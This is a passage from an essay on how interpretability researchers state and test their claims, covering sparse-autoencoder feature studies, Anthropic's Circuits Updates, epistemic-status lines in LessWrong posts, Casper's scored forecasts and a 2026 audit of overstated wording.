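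To check that the feature wasn't just a single neuron, the team looked for neurons with Arabic script in any of the 20 texts that activated them most strongly. They found one neuron, and only one of its 20 texts contained Arabic script. The neuron whose activity correlated most with the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

Finally, the team trained a second model from a different random starting point, trained an autoencoder on it, and found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's. The two features' effects on the output tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. The team argues that both features promote Arabic tokens, but that their many small, largely random effects on other tokens dominate the calculation. This is plausible, and a third measure, which combined activity with effects on the tokens that actually came next, agreed well with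 activity alone. Still, the case for universality would have looked much weaker if the team had committed in advance to comparing the features by their output effects.

### Measurements without a pass mark

The team did the same for three other features. One responds to DNA sequences, one to Hebrew, and one to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

| Feature | Correlation with an independent score for the context | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
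|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |

These numbers are more useful to a critic than "strong" or "medium" because another researcher can repeat each measurement, and because a feature can do well on one claim and badly on another. For example, the base64 feature recurs in the second model but matches its independent score poorly.

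However, Bricken and colleagues did not count 0.38 as a failure. They argued that the score was too broad because it also picks up hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. They may well be right, but they set no threshold for any of the five claims, so it's unclear what correlation would have led them to abandon one. A later audit of interpretability papers coded this one as having no falsifiability test, plausibly because it set no thresholds.

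The team admitted that they had cherry-picked the four features because their contexts were easy to define by computer. They presented the four only as an existence proof and ran separate tests of typical features. One author scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. On a scale where anything above 8 seemed "quite interpretable", the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Across the whole run, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. These comparisons were riskier tests than the four case studies because they could have failed to favor features.

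Neel Nanda, by then an outside researcher, trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and reported that the core results seemed to replicate. He also found that more than half of his features hardly ever fired, and that nearly all of these detected the same direction, which he couldn't interpret.

### Which claims survived in the larger model

Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. For the features it examined most closely, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the paper kept two of the five claims, specificity and downstream effect. It compared features with neurons in bulk instead of one by one. It left out sensitivity, and it didn't test universality because it studied only one model.

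Two months later, in the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, one of Anthropic's series of informal notes, the team explained why sensitivity is harder to check than specificity. Researchers can check specificity just by reading the texts on which a feature fires, but to check sensitivity they have to find texts that contain the concept, whether or not the feature fires. This is easy for Arabic script, which a computer can recognise by its character codes, but no simple rule finds every mention of brain science.

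The team therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant each of four concepts was to 160,000 snippets of text, on a scale from 0 to 10. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to test. For the other three, the team concluded that the features were "not perfectly described" by their assigned concepts. They found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic, but weren't sure that this explained all the mismatches.

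Sensitivity is important for safety. A feature that fires only on harmful requests has perfect specificity, but a monitor built on it could still miss most harmful requests. Dropping the sensitivity claim made the larger study easier to do, but that claim was also the one most likely to fail.

### Features that do not fire when they should

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested a feature's sensitivity without first describing its concept in words. They gave a language model 15 texts on which the feature fires, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

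The team tested an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were similar to the originals, the team had people compare a sample of them with the originals without knowing where each text came from. The reviewers judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

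Most interpretable features therefore passed, but the 6% may be too low. The team excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, which removed 79% of the features in autoencoders of this size and may have favoured simple ones. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got wider. One known cause is "feature absorption". An autoencoder can reduce its activation penalty by letting a feature for algebra fire without the feature for mathematics, so the mathematics feature fails to fire on algebra. The Arabic feature seems to show a similar split, since it did not fire on "al-" but another feature did.

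The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24. Bricken and colleagues were right to list specificity and sensitivity as separate claims, because a feature whose examples seem to fit one concept may still fail to activate on many other instances of that concept.

### Is there one true list of features?

Bricken and colleagues did not include among their five claims that an autoencoder finds all of a model's features, or that its features can't be divided further. They discussed these questions separately. They had seen features split in larger autoencoders. For example, a single base64 feature became three, one mainly for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. They conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited size would return some ideal set of features, and that smaller ones return less precise features that cover roughly the same range.

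Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving features between autoencoders of different sizes. They compared one with 768 features and one with 1,536, both trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They called a feature in the larger autoencoder novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. By this measure, 657 features, or 43%, were novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller autoencoder had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

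The cutoff has some empirical basis. Adding a feature below it to the smaller autoencoder tended to reduce the error, while adding one above it tended to increase the error, because the autoencoder then represented the same information twice. Adding all the novel features cut the error by almost 10%. So the smaller autoencoder was missing information, whereas the conjecture implies that it only describes the same information more coarsely. An autoencoder with 768 features was perhaps bound to miss a lot, since the layer has 768 dimensions, but the team also found novel features at each of the larger sizes they compared.

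Larger autoencoders had a different problem, which was that they could learn single features for combinations of simpler ones. An autoencoder with six features, for three colours and three shapes, needs two active features to represent a blue square. One with nine features can give every combination its own feature and use only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty but adds no information. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is far from complete, but it shows that a highly specific feature can still be a compound.

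A model's features could be real even if autoencoders of different sizes divide them up differently, but the universality claim would face a more direct threat if the results depended on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs, and counted a feature as shared if its partner had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back. Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia 160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoder was four times as large. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of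 the others. Some of these one-off features were easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature will not necessarily recur.

The low figures don't overturn the 2023 results. They come from "TopK" autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty, like those used in 2023, were more stable, and Leask and colleagues matched 94% of features between autoencoders of the same size in GPT-2 Small. The Arabic feature also passed a harder test by recurring in a different language model. Bricken and colleagues had argued that universality would be significant evidence that features are "real", but that argument applies to a particular feature only if someone has checked whether that feature recurs.

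In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) have since made such a check routine by estimating the probability that a feature similar to a given one will appear in a new autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in text, but groups of them could span the same low-dimensional space across runs, with each run dividing that space differently. The 2023 claim treated universality as something a feature has or lacks. A probability of recurrence is more informative, and other researchers can check it by training more autoencoders.

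### One notice for many claims

The team also published informal notes while it was writing these papers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* opens with a request that readers treat the results as they would a colleague's "thoughts or preliminary experiments for a few minutes at a lab meeting", rather than as a mature paper. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* opens with the same words.

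The notice applies to everything below it, so readers can't use it to tell a solid result from a shaky one. It covers both early work that the team expects to publish and minor points that will probably never become a paper, but it doesn't identify which notes are which. A result can be too minor for a paper and still be quite certain. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) for July, for example, includes a review of other groups' work on biological models. In one case, a feature fired on a protein that lacked the expected label in one database, and a second database confirmed that the label belonged there. The same notice covers that finding and the team's own untested ideas.

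The notice has applied to early versions of work that later appeared in full papers. The May 2023 edition included an early note on the method behind *Towards Monosemanticity*, which came out about four months later. Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates* reported preliminary features that fire on the same concept in many languages, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* confirmed this in Claude 3 Sonnet that May.

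The same January edition introduced "ghost grads", a technique for reviving dead features, which never fire and so waste computing power. It adds a term to the training loss that pushes dead features towards explaining whatever the autoencoder currently gets wrong. The team wrote that it worked "significantly better" than their previous method of periodically resetting the weights of dead features. Researchers elsewhere found that ghost grads did worse than resetting. By the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team had stopped using either method because fewer than 1% of its features were dead.

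Readers in January could not tell from the notice that the claim about ghost grads would hold up less well than the one about languages. The later correction was much more useful because anyone who finds the claim now also sees what happened to it. The team added a line above the original description saying that its views had changed and pointing to the March update.

Some individual notes give better guidance than the notice does. The January team had "moderate" confidence in its labels for features in an eight-layer model, less than it had in the features examined closely in 2023. In July, Olah proposed new definitions of a linear representation and wrote that he was "not at all confident" that they would last. Another July note described the team's struggle to reproduce a result from one of its own early papers, tables that show which words an attention head connects. In the best runs,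 about 25–75% of entries were interpretable. The team advised researchers to be suspicious of any table where the share was below about 10%, because they might be "interpreting" mirages. That threshold is a clearer warning sign than anything in the list of five claims. The note on ghost grads had no such qualification of its own, but one reversal doesn't show that unqualified notes fail more often.

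The notice probably helps the team publish things that would otherwise stay private. In January 2024 they described trying to find features in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They had hoped that the error would stop falling sharply at a particular number of features, which would have suggested that the network had that many, but they reported that it didn't. The team also used the updates to check other people's work. In a mid-2024 note on their research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, they confirmed that TopK and another new type of autoencoder combined low error with few active features better than the L1 kind did. Only later work showed that TopK autoencoders depend more on their starting weights.

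### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) stud​ies how Claude 3.5 Haiku performs tasks such as writing rhymes and suggesting medical diagnoses. The team traced each response with a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, and produces a graph of the steps between prompt and answer. Because the graph describes the imitation, the team also had to intervene on the original model to check that it worked the same way.

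"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also warns that its case studies are successes, that even these capture only a small part of what the model does, and that the method works poorly on long prompts and on questions about why a model did not do something.

Few interpretability papers report how often their method fails, and the 25% figure partly answers the complaint that published arguments are a biased sample. Readers who apply the method to a new prompt can expect it to fail most of the time. The figure measures how often the team judged an explanation satisfying, which is not the share of explanations that are correct, since a satisfying explanation can be wrong. It also isn't the chance that a published explanation is right, because the team published only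 explanations that seemed to work and then tested them by intervention. A confidence level for each case study would have shown how likely the team thought each published explanation was to be right.

In the *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, the team returned to the third claim of 2023, downstream effect, and reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. Other recent papers cover emotion concepts, introspection, and training Claude to describe its own internal state in words. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, carries short summaries in which the wording is the only indication of confidence. The summary of the 2022 induction-heads paper calls it "an exploration of the hypothesis". The summary of a 2025 paper says the team found "evidence that" models can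 introspect, and the summary of a July 2026 paper says they found that Claude maintains a small, privileged set of representations it can report on and reason with.

The 2022 table of evidence grades did not become a norm, even within the team. Its best-known papers, *Towards Monosemanticity*, *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, all omit it. A table would have been less useful in the first two, which mostly make separate claims about individual features and report a measurement for each. It would have suited *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* well, because the team tested some of that paper's case studies more thoroughly than others. A row for each case study would have shown critics where to start.

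## Epistemic-status lines and numerical predictions in LessWrong interpretability posts

The notice on Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* applies to everything below it. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish early work, some authors instead give each part of a post its own epistemic status. Neel Nanda did this in a 2022 post about grokking, based on work he had begun with Tom Lieberum. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later, fairly suddenly, starts getting new ones right.

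### The network that learned to add

Nanda most closely studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 plus 20 is 7. He trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs. The network memorised these within about 1,000 passes through the data, but it began to do well on the other pairs only after about 9,000.

Nanda worked out from the weights what the trained network does. It turns each number *x* into waves, $\cos(wx)$ and $\sin(wx)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for a few whole numbers *k*. It then multiplies the waves for the two inputs and combines the products:

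$$\cos(w(x+y)) = \cos(wx)\cos(wy) - \sin(wx)\sin(wy)$$

A matching formula gives $\sin(w(x+y))$. The network uses these to give each possible answer *z* a score proportional to $\cos(w(x+y-z))$, which is highest when *z* is correct. Because the waves repeat every 113 steps, the network needs no separate calculation for the remainder. With a single wave, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right one 1, so the network adds waves of five frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer.

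A sum of such waves explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and the network's error fell when Nanda replaced the real outputs with that sum. He also removed the waves in *x* + *y* from the outputs at different stages of training and measured the error on the training examples. Removing them should barely raise the error of a network that only memorises. The increase in error grew steadily long before performance on new pairs improved, so the network was already building the general method while it seemed to be only memorising.

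### What the status lines covered

Each of the three main parts of the post has a status line followed by its findings or arguments:

| Part of the post | Nanda's stated confidence, shortened |
|---|---|
| Sudden improvements, or "phase changes", in several small tasks | Confident in the experiments, more speculative beyond toy settings |
| Why grokking happens | Fairly speculative, probably very incomplete, "could easily be totally wrong" |
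| The addition network | Confident in how it works, "shakier" on how and why it develops |

The three epistemic-status lines in Nanda's post are much more informative than one label for the whole post, because two of them separate what he observed from what he inferred. But the list of key claims near the top has no status line. Its first item is "Grokking is really about phase changes", and the explanation behind that claim comes under the status line that expresses the least confidence. Readers who see only the list get the claim in its boldest wording and miss Nanda's doubt about the explanation.

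It is also unclear whether the lines cover claims from earlier work. In the part on phase changes, Nanda wrote that induction heads "are the main mechanism" behind in-context learning in large language models. Only months earlier, he had co-written the paper that graded the evidence for this claim "Medium, Correlational". A reader could easily assume that his confidence in "the empirical results" extended to the claim.

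### Which claims held

The claim about the addition network has held up best. A peer-reviewed version by Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues was a spotlight paper at ICLR 2023, a major machine-learning conference. Nanda later reviewed his own post and thought its main contribution was to prove that researchers could reverse-engineer an unexpected algorithm from a trained network.

Nanda also conceded that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand". The 2022 post had mentioned some of them in footnotes. For example, the network's first layer represented six frequencies but its neurons used only five, and a small unexplained change occurred after 43,000 passes, which Nanda avoided by studying an earlier snapshot. He had nevertheless written that he was "pretty confident" he had "fully" reverse-engineered the network. These details are a reason to doubt the word "fully", rather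 than the algorithm he described.

The claim also turned out to be narrower than the list at the top suggested. In that list, Nanda referred to "the algorithm learned to do modular addition", as if there were only one, but in 2023 Zhong and colleagues described networks that instead use the "pizza" algorithm, which works from the midpoint between two numbers on a circle. This didn't contradict the status line, which was about "this network". Nanda had also found the algorithm from his original network in a simpler one without attention, but he said he hadn't checked different training runs exhaustively.

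Nanda's explanation of grokking has held up better than his warning that it "could easily be totally wrong" might suggest. He argued that training penalised large weights, which favours the general method because it is simpler than memorising every pair. But the parts of that method are useful only in combination, so the network learns to memorise first. One commenter argued that the sudden change was a side effect of the training algorithm, AdamW, and illustrated this with a tiny linear model, but later ran the model, saw no grokking and withdrew the argument. Another group has since explained grokking by the efficiency of competing circuits, which is close to Nanda's account.

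By February 2023 Nanda sounded more confident about training as well. He said on the AXRP podcast that he had tried hard to understand the finished network, and that what happened during training then "just fell out". His measurements support his account of what happened during training, but they are weaker evidence of why it happened.

It is still least certain whether the findings extend beyond toy settings. In his review, Nanda warned that treating grokking as a key insight into how language models learn can be misleading, since grokking requires just the right amount of data and a lot of repetition. He thought grokking gave "some hints" that individual circuits form suddenly, but wanted much more evidence from real models.

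The status lines therefore ranked the claims roughly correctly. Most readers could have guessed the order, because a claim about one small network is nearly always safer than a claim about networks in general. The lines were more useful for showing that Nanda doubted his own explanation, which readers might otherwise have missed because he wrote it so persuasively.

In the conference version, some of that distinction depended on where the material appeared. Nanda recalled that peer review improved the writing and experiments but meant that some of the more interesting speculation moved to an appendix. Readers can infer from this placement that a claim isn't central to the paper, but not how likely the authors think it is to be true.

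### Too strong on purpose

An author can also use a status line to admit to overstating the case. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique of the idea that interpretability will make AI safer, opens with a status line in which the author claims to know the subject well and admits to having "erred on the side of making claims that were too strong". The author did this so that readers could disagree about precise points, instead of adding an exception to every sentence.

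This works well for some of the claims. The author argues that researchers use interpretability to explain phenomena, such as grokking, after others have discovered them, not to predict them. The author asks whether there are any counterexamples, and a critic needs only one good case to answer. A claim like "interpretability has so far had limited predictive value" would be much harder to refute.

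The drawback is that readers can't tell what the author really believes. The critique says that trying to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking for dangerous ones is "doomed from the start." The author is most confident about this section, but the opening line's warning of exaggeration applies here too, so "doomed" might mean a 1% or a 20% chance of success. If the approach worked, the author could say that the wording was too strong on purpose. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had also defended strong claims, but they accepted that the claims might prove wrong, which is a bigger risk than saying in advance that they are exaggerated.

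### Ten probabilities for one paper

The critique also argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, was similarly concerned that interpretability teams showed hand-picked successes without comparing their tools with simpler methods. On 5 May 2024, he gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do. He scored these predictions in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) on the day that paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out.

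The last column shows the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| What the paper might do, shortened | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Change the model's behaviour through hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
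| Fine-tune through features better than standard methods do | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Show that the autoencoder blocks abilities absent from its training data | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour present in that data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Find and fix a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Use the autoencoder to detect unusual inputs | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | 0.01 |
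| Make arbitrary edits rather than hand-picked ones | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The average of the last column is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability and $o_i$ the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Casper's score was 0.022. Someone who correctly guessed that three of the ten things would happen, but not which ones, could have scored 0.21 by giving each a probability of 30%.

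The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the expected squared gap is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse. Nothing similar is possible with Nanda's "fairly speculative". One reader might take it to mean 30% and another 10%, and if the explanation turned out to be right, the squared gap would be 0.49 on the first reading and 0.81 on the second.

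Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* for each thing it didn't do, where *p* was the probability he had assigned, rather than using the Brier score. The total was −0.74, which is the three things that happened minus the 3.74 he expected, given his probabilities. It measures how the paper compared with his expectations, not how good his predictions were. A forecaster who had said 30% for everything would have given the paper zero.

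He concluded that the paper had "underperformed" his expectations. Readers can use his numbers to check how surprising this was. By his own estimates, if the seven less likely events were independent, there was about a 33% chance that none of them would happen, so the result is weak evidence that the paper was disappointing. His stronger argument, which doesn't depend on the score, was that Anthropic still hadn't shown that its method could compete with other techniques on practical tasks.

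If Casper's probabilities were exactly right, his expected Brier score would have been about 0.10. He did better than that, so he may have been too cautious or a bit lucky. We can't tell which from this one list, because even with the right probabilities, the likelier outcome would occur all ten times about 25% of the time if the events were independent. The first three predictions were also fairly safe, because researchers had already done similar things.

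Casper also had to judge the outcomes himself. Anthropic had identified features related to safety and used some features to steer the model. He counted this towards the third prediction but "definitely" not the sixth, because Anthropic hadn't shown that its approach was competitive. Counting the sixth as well would have raised his Brier score to 0.072. When a commenter asked whether the steering examples were a practical task, Casper answered that they were hand-picked and had no baseline.

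Someone else judged a follow-up question in 2025, on the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. To resolve as "yes", it required researchers to publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, with a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. Traders put the chance at 16% in an earlier snapshot. The market's creator presumed that it hadn't happened, invited anyone who disagreed to make the case, and resolved the market as "no" in June. That answer is probably right, but it is based on nobody having offered a convincing counterexample.

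Later in 2024 Casper made eight new predictions about the next such paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, each requiring a comparison with other methods. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that a good result on any one item would probably become its own paper, so the number of items in the "next paper" would depend on how a team divided up its work. They recommended predicting what would happen by a given date instead.

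### Predictions before the maze results

Unlike Casper, who forecast other people's work, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) asked readers to forecast his own team's experiments. He did this in the 2023 post *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, before releasing the results. Team members had also recorded their own predictions individually to guard against hindsight bias, and Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

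Turner's team was studying a network that moves a mouse through a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the team put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner suspected that the network had several goals, activated in different situations, rather than one fixed goal. This idea is known as shard theory.

One set of questions was about which distances would make the mouse more likely to choose the cheese at a fork, after controlling for the other distances. Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, analysed 8,000 random mazes and found four useful distances. Together these correctly predicted the mouse's choice in 83.3% of 2,000 further mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing the cheese.

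Three of the four effects were in the direction the team expected. For example, the mouse was more likely to choose cheese that looked close to the fork, even after the team accounted for path length. Turner had proposed testing this before the project began, although the team later called its evidence for the effect weak. The fourth effect was the opposite of what the team expected: the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was farther from the top-right corner. One reader had assigned a probability of only 32–40% to different versions of the team's expectation for this effect, and had also predicted the other three directions correctly.

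The fourth distance had the expected effect when the team analysed it alone, but the questionnaire had specified "controlling for the other factors", so the prediction still failed as written. The team said so, and suggested that a more sophisticated statistical model would probably explain the anomaly. That may be true, but a commenter on the questionnaire had warned about this freedom to explain away an error and keep a favoured assumption. The commenter suggested writing down what to expect if the assumption held and if it didn't.

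Another question was difficult to score. Turner asked whether, in at least 75% of random mazes, the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of places by changing no more than 0.01% of the network's activations. Readers gave probabilities from 1% to 40%. The team then found that changing one of the 32,768 activations in a layer, or about 0.003%, could often attract the mouse to a chosen spot. But this worked reliably only for places towards the top right, and the team hadn't measured how often it worked across mazes. The result was more impressive than most readers had expected, but nobody could say whether it met the 75% condition. Turner also admitted that he had tried this edit without recording a prediction first.

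Some questions depended on the team's own judgement. One asked for the probability that "we will conclude" that the network combined a part that seeks cheese with a part that seeks the corner. One reader answered "conclude what you want%". The team found evidence of both parts but said it had been a mistake to describe the mouse's goals as just a combination of the two, a conclusion that could be used to support almost any answer.

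Turner also recorded how his confidence changed. The team computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations without cheese from those with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations in a maze, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Turner gave a 60% chance that the same kind of arithmetic could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without further training. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March 2023, after a few similar vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% on 9 March, after new results.

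In 2024, after Anthropic released a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified, Turner returned to "claim the points" for his prediction. He remembered it as a 60% credence that the technique would be "a big deal" for language models. The recorded claim was narrower, and he had added at the time that whether the technique would work well or reliably was "another question entirely". If the recorded claim counts as true, the squared errors for his 60%, 35% and 65% estimates are 0.16, 0.42 and 0.12, respectively. His later comment mentions only the 60%, but readers can see the other two estimates because he dated each update.

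## Whether the wording matches the evidence, and whether readers keep the qualifications

Casper's forecasts are unusual because readers could score them afterwards. Most confidence labels in interpretability papers are words like "speculative" or "fairly confident", without numbers, and almost nobody checks them later. A sceptic could easily dismiss such labels as a display of modesty.

### The case that labels are for show

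A sceptic might argue that labelling a bold claim "speculative" lets an author keep the attention it attracts and escape blame if it fails. The label takes only one word, and because nobody tracks whether these claims hold up, an author who labels everything speculative faces no consequences.

A little algebra makes the argument sharper. Suppose a claim has probability *q* of being true, and its author gains credit *C* if it holds and takes blame *B* if it fails. A label removes a fraction *b* of the blame. It may also remove a fraction *c* of the credit, since a tentative discovery impresses people less. Adding the label changes the author's expected return by

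$$(1-q)\,bB - q\,cC$$

If *c* is zero, this is positive for every claim that isn't certain, so all authors would gain by adding the label, whatever they privately believed, and readers would learn nothing from it. The label is informative only if it reduces an author's credit, because the more confident authors will then leave it off. If blame and credit are equal and the label halves both, authors gain by adding it only to claims that are less than 50% likely to be true. If it still halves the blame but removes only a twentieth of the credit, that threshold rises to about 91%.

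Ordinary hedges seem to tell readers little. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to look for hedges in journal articles and found them in nearly all articles in most fields, so the presence of a word like "may" doesn't help readers tell those articles apart. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, describes people's preference for words over numbers as "potentially strategic".

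All of this can happen without dishonesty. Readers cannot tell from a label whether its author was honest or cynical, because both could write exactly the same one.

### What a specific label puts at risk

The argument fits vague labels much better than specific ones. "Strong, Causal" implies that somebody intervened on the model, and a critic can check this against the description of the experiments before anyone knows whether the claim is true. Olsson and colleagues, for example, graded some evidence from small models with MLPs "Strong, Mechanistic" but also said that they couldn't reverse-engineer induction heads in such models. A critic can object that the grade conflicts with this admission, which would have been much harder if they had only called the evidence "robust". An author can therefore be blamed for a wrong grade even if the claim itself is true.

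Authors can also have honest reasons to express confidence in words rather than numbers. *Verbal probabilities*, a study of how people interpret such terms, reports that many organisations use words to avoid false precision or an "illusion of rigor". An author with no good basis for choosing 70% over 60% might reasonably write "likely". But this justifies vagueness only about probabilities, not about facts the author knows, such as whether they ran an ablation.

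In 2026, two groups checked whether authors' wording goes beyond what their methods can show. Neither group selected papers for having claim lists or confidence labels, so their results mainly show how well ordinary wording conveys the evidence when authors don't grade it.

### Verbs that outrun the experiments

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers dated 2021 to 2026. They rated each claim twice on a three-level scale, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording asserted.

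| Rung | Typical methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Training a simple classifier, or "probe", to read a concept from the activations | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Ablating components or overwriting activations | "mediates", "causally affects" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, tests of whether a component is necessary | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

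A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether the model would have refused this very prompt with other activations. The team also put claims of necessity and uniqueness on this rung. The gap for each claim is

$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim rung} - \text{method rung})$$

If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a sentence is plural, writing that the layer "encodes" this leaves a gap of two between the wording and the evidence. Writing that an ablation found "the circuit" leaves a gap of one.

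The team left out one claim that had no empirical method. Among the remaining 185 claims, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one and 23 had a gap of two. The wording therefore allowed a stronger reading than the method supported in 99 claims, or 53.5%. The 95% interval, adjusted for similarity between claims from the same paper, was roughly 44–63%. Twelve of the 99 mismatches came only from conventional phrases such as "the circuit", which might just mean the circuit that the authors found. Counting those twelve as matches lowers the figure to 47%.

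The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), which suggests that authors don't overstate claims merely because abstracts are short. It averaged 64% in papers about finding circuits and 35% in papers about practical applications. The applied papers more often described how well a tool worked, so they had less need for verbs like "encodes".

These percentages depend heavily on who does the coding. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications with some human oversight. The team then had 43 of the 186 claims checked against the original papers, and 84% of those needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, repeated the classification using the same instructions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the methods but only 0.56 for both the wording and the gap. Before seeing the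 data, the team had set a target of 0.6 for methods and wording, and it reported that wording missed the target.

The share of claims with a mismatch ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found mismatches in 42% with the fixed instructions, almost 12 percentage points fewer than in its original session. Every model found a mismatch in at least a third of claims, so the problem probably isn't an artefact of one coder, though models trained on similar text may share biases.

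Whether a claim counts as overstated also depends heavily on how the verb "encodes" is read. The coding rules put it on the top rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. By the checklist's definition, a researcher who trains a probe and writes "encodes" hasn't overstated anything. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use the word this way.

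The team warns against citing the results as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. The audit measured whether claims were overstated, not whether the findings were wrong. In one of the team's examples, an unnamed paper's claim to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm counts as overstated under the coding rules, even though several groups had replicated the paper's findings.

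### What happened to the hedges

In the audit by Joshi and colleagues, annotators coded hedged claims as if they had no hedge, so "may encode" went on the same rung as "encodes". The team chose this rule to measure what a policymaker or a hurried reader might take away. The main hypothesis of the 2022 induction-heads paper is a causal claim openly graded "Medium, Correlational". It would presumably still count as a mismatch, because the coding doesn't take the grade into account.

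The rule seems to have had little effect on the overall mismatch rate. Annotators noted an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 mismatched claims, and counting those three as matches would lower the rate from 53.5% to 51.9%. This suggests that authors don't routinely hedge their boldest claims, though the annotators' notes may have missed some hedges, and others may have been elsewhere in the papers. The team says that many authors write strongly in the abstract and add their caveats in the body. Abstracts and main texts had similar mismatch rates, but that comparison can't test the team's view, because a caveat never lowered a claim's rung.

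The audit also can't show whether hedged claims match their evidence better than unhedged ones, because the team didn't report how many of the 86 matching claims were hedged.

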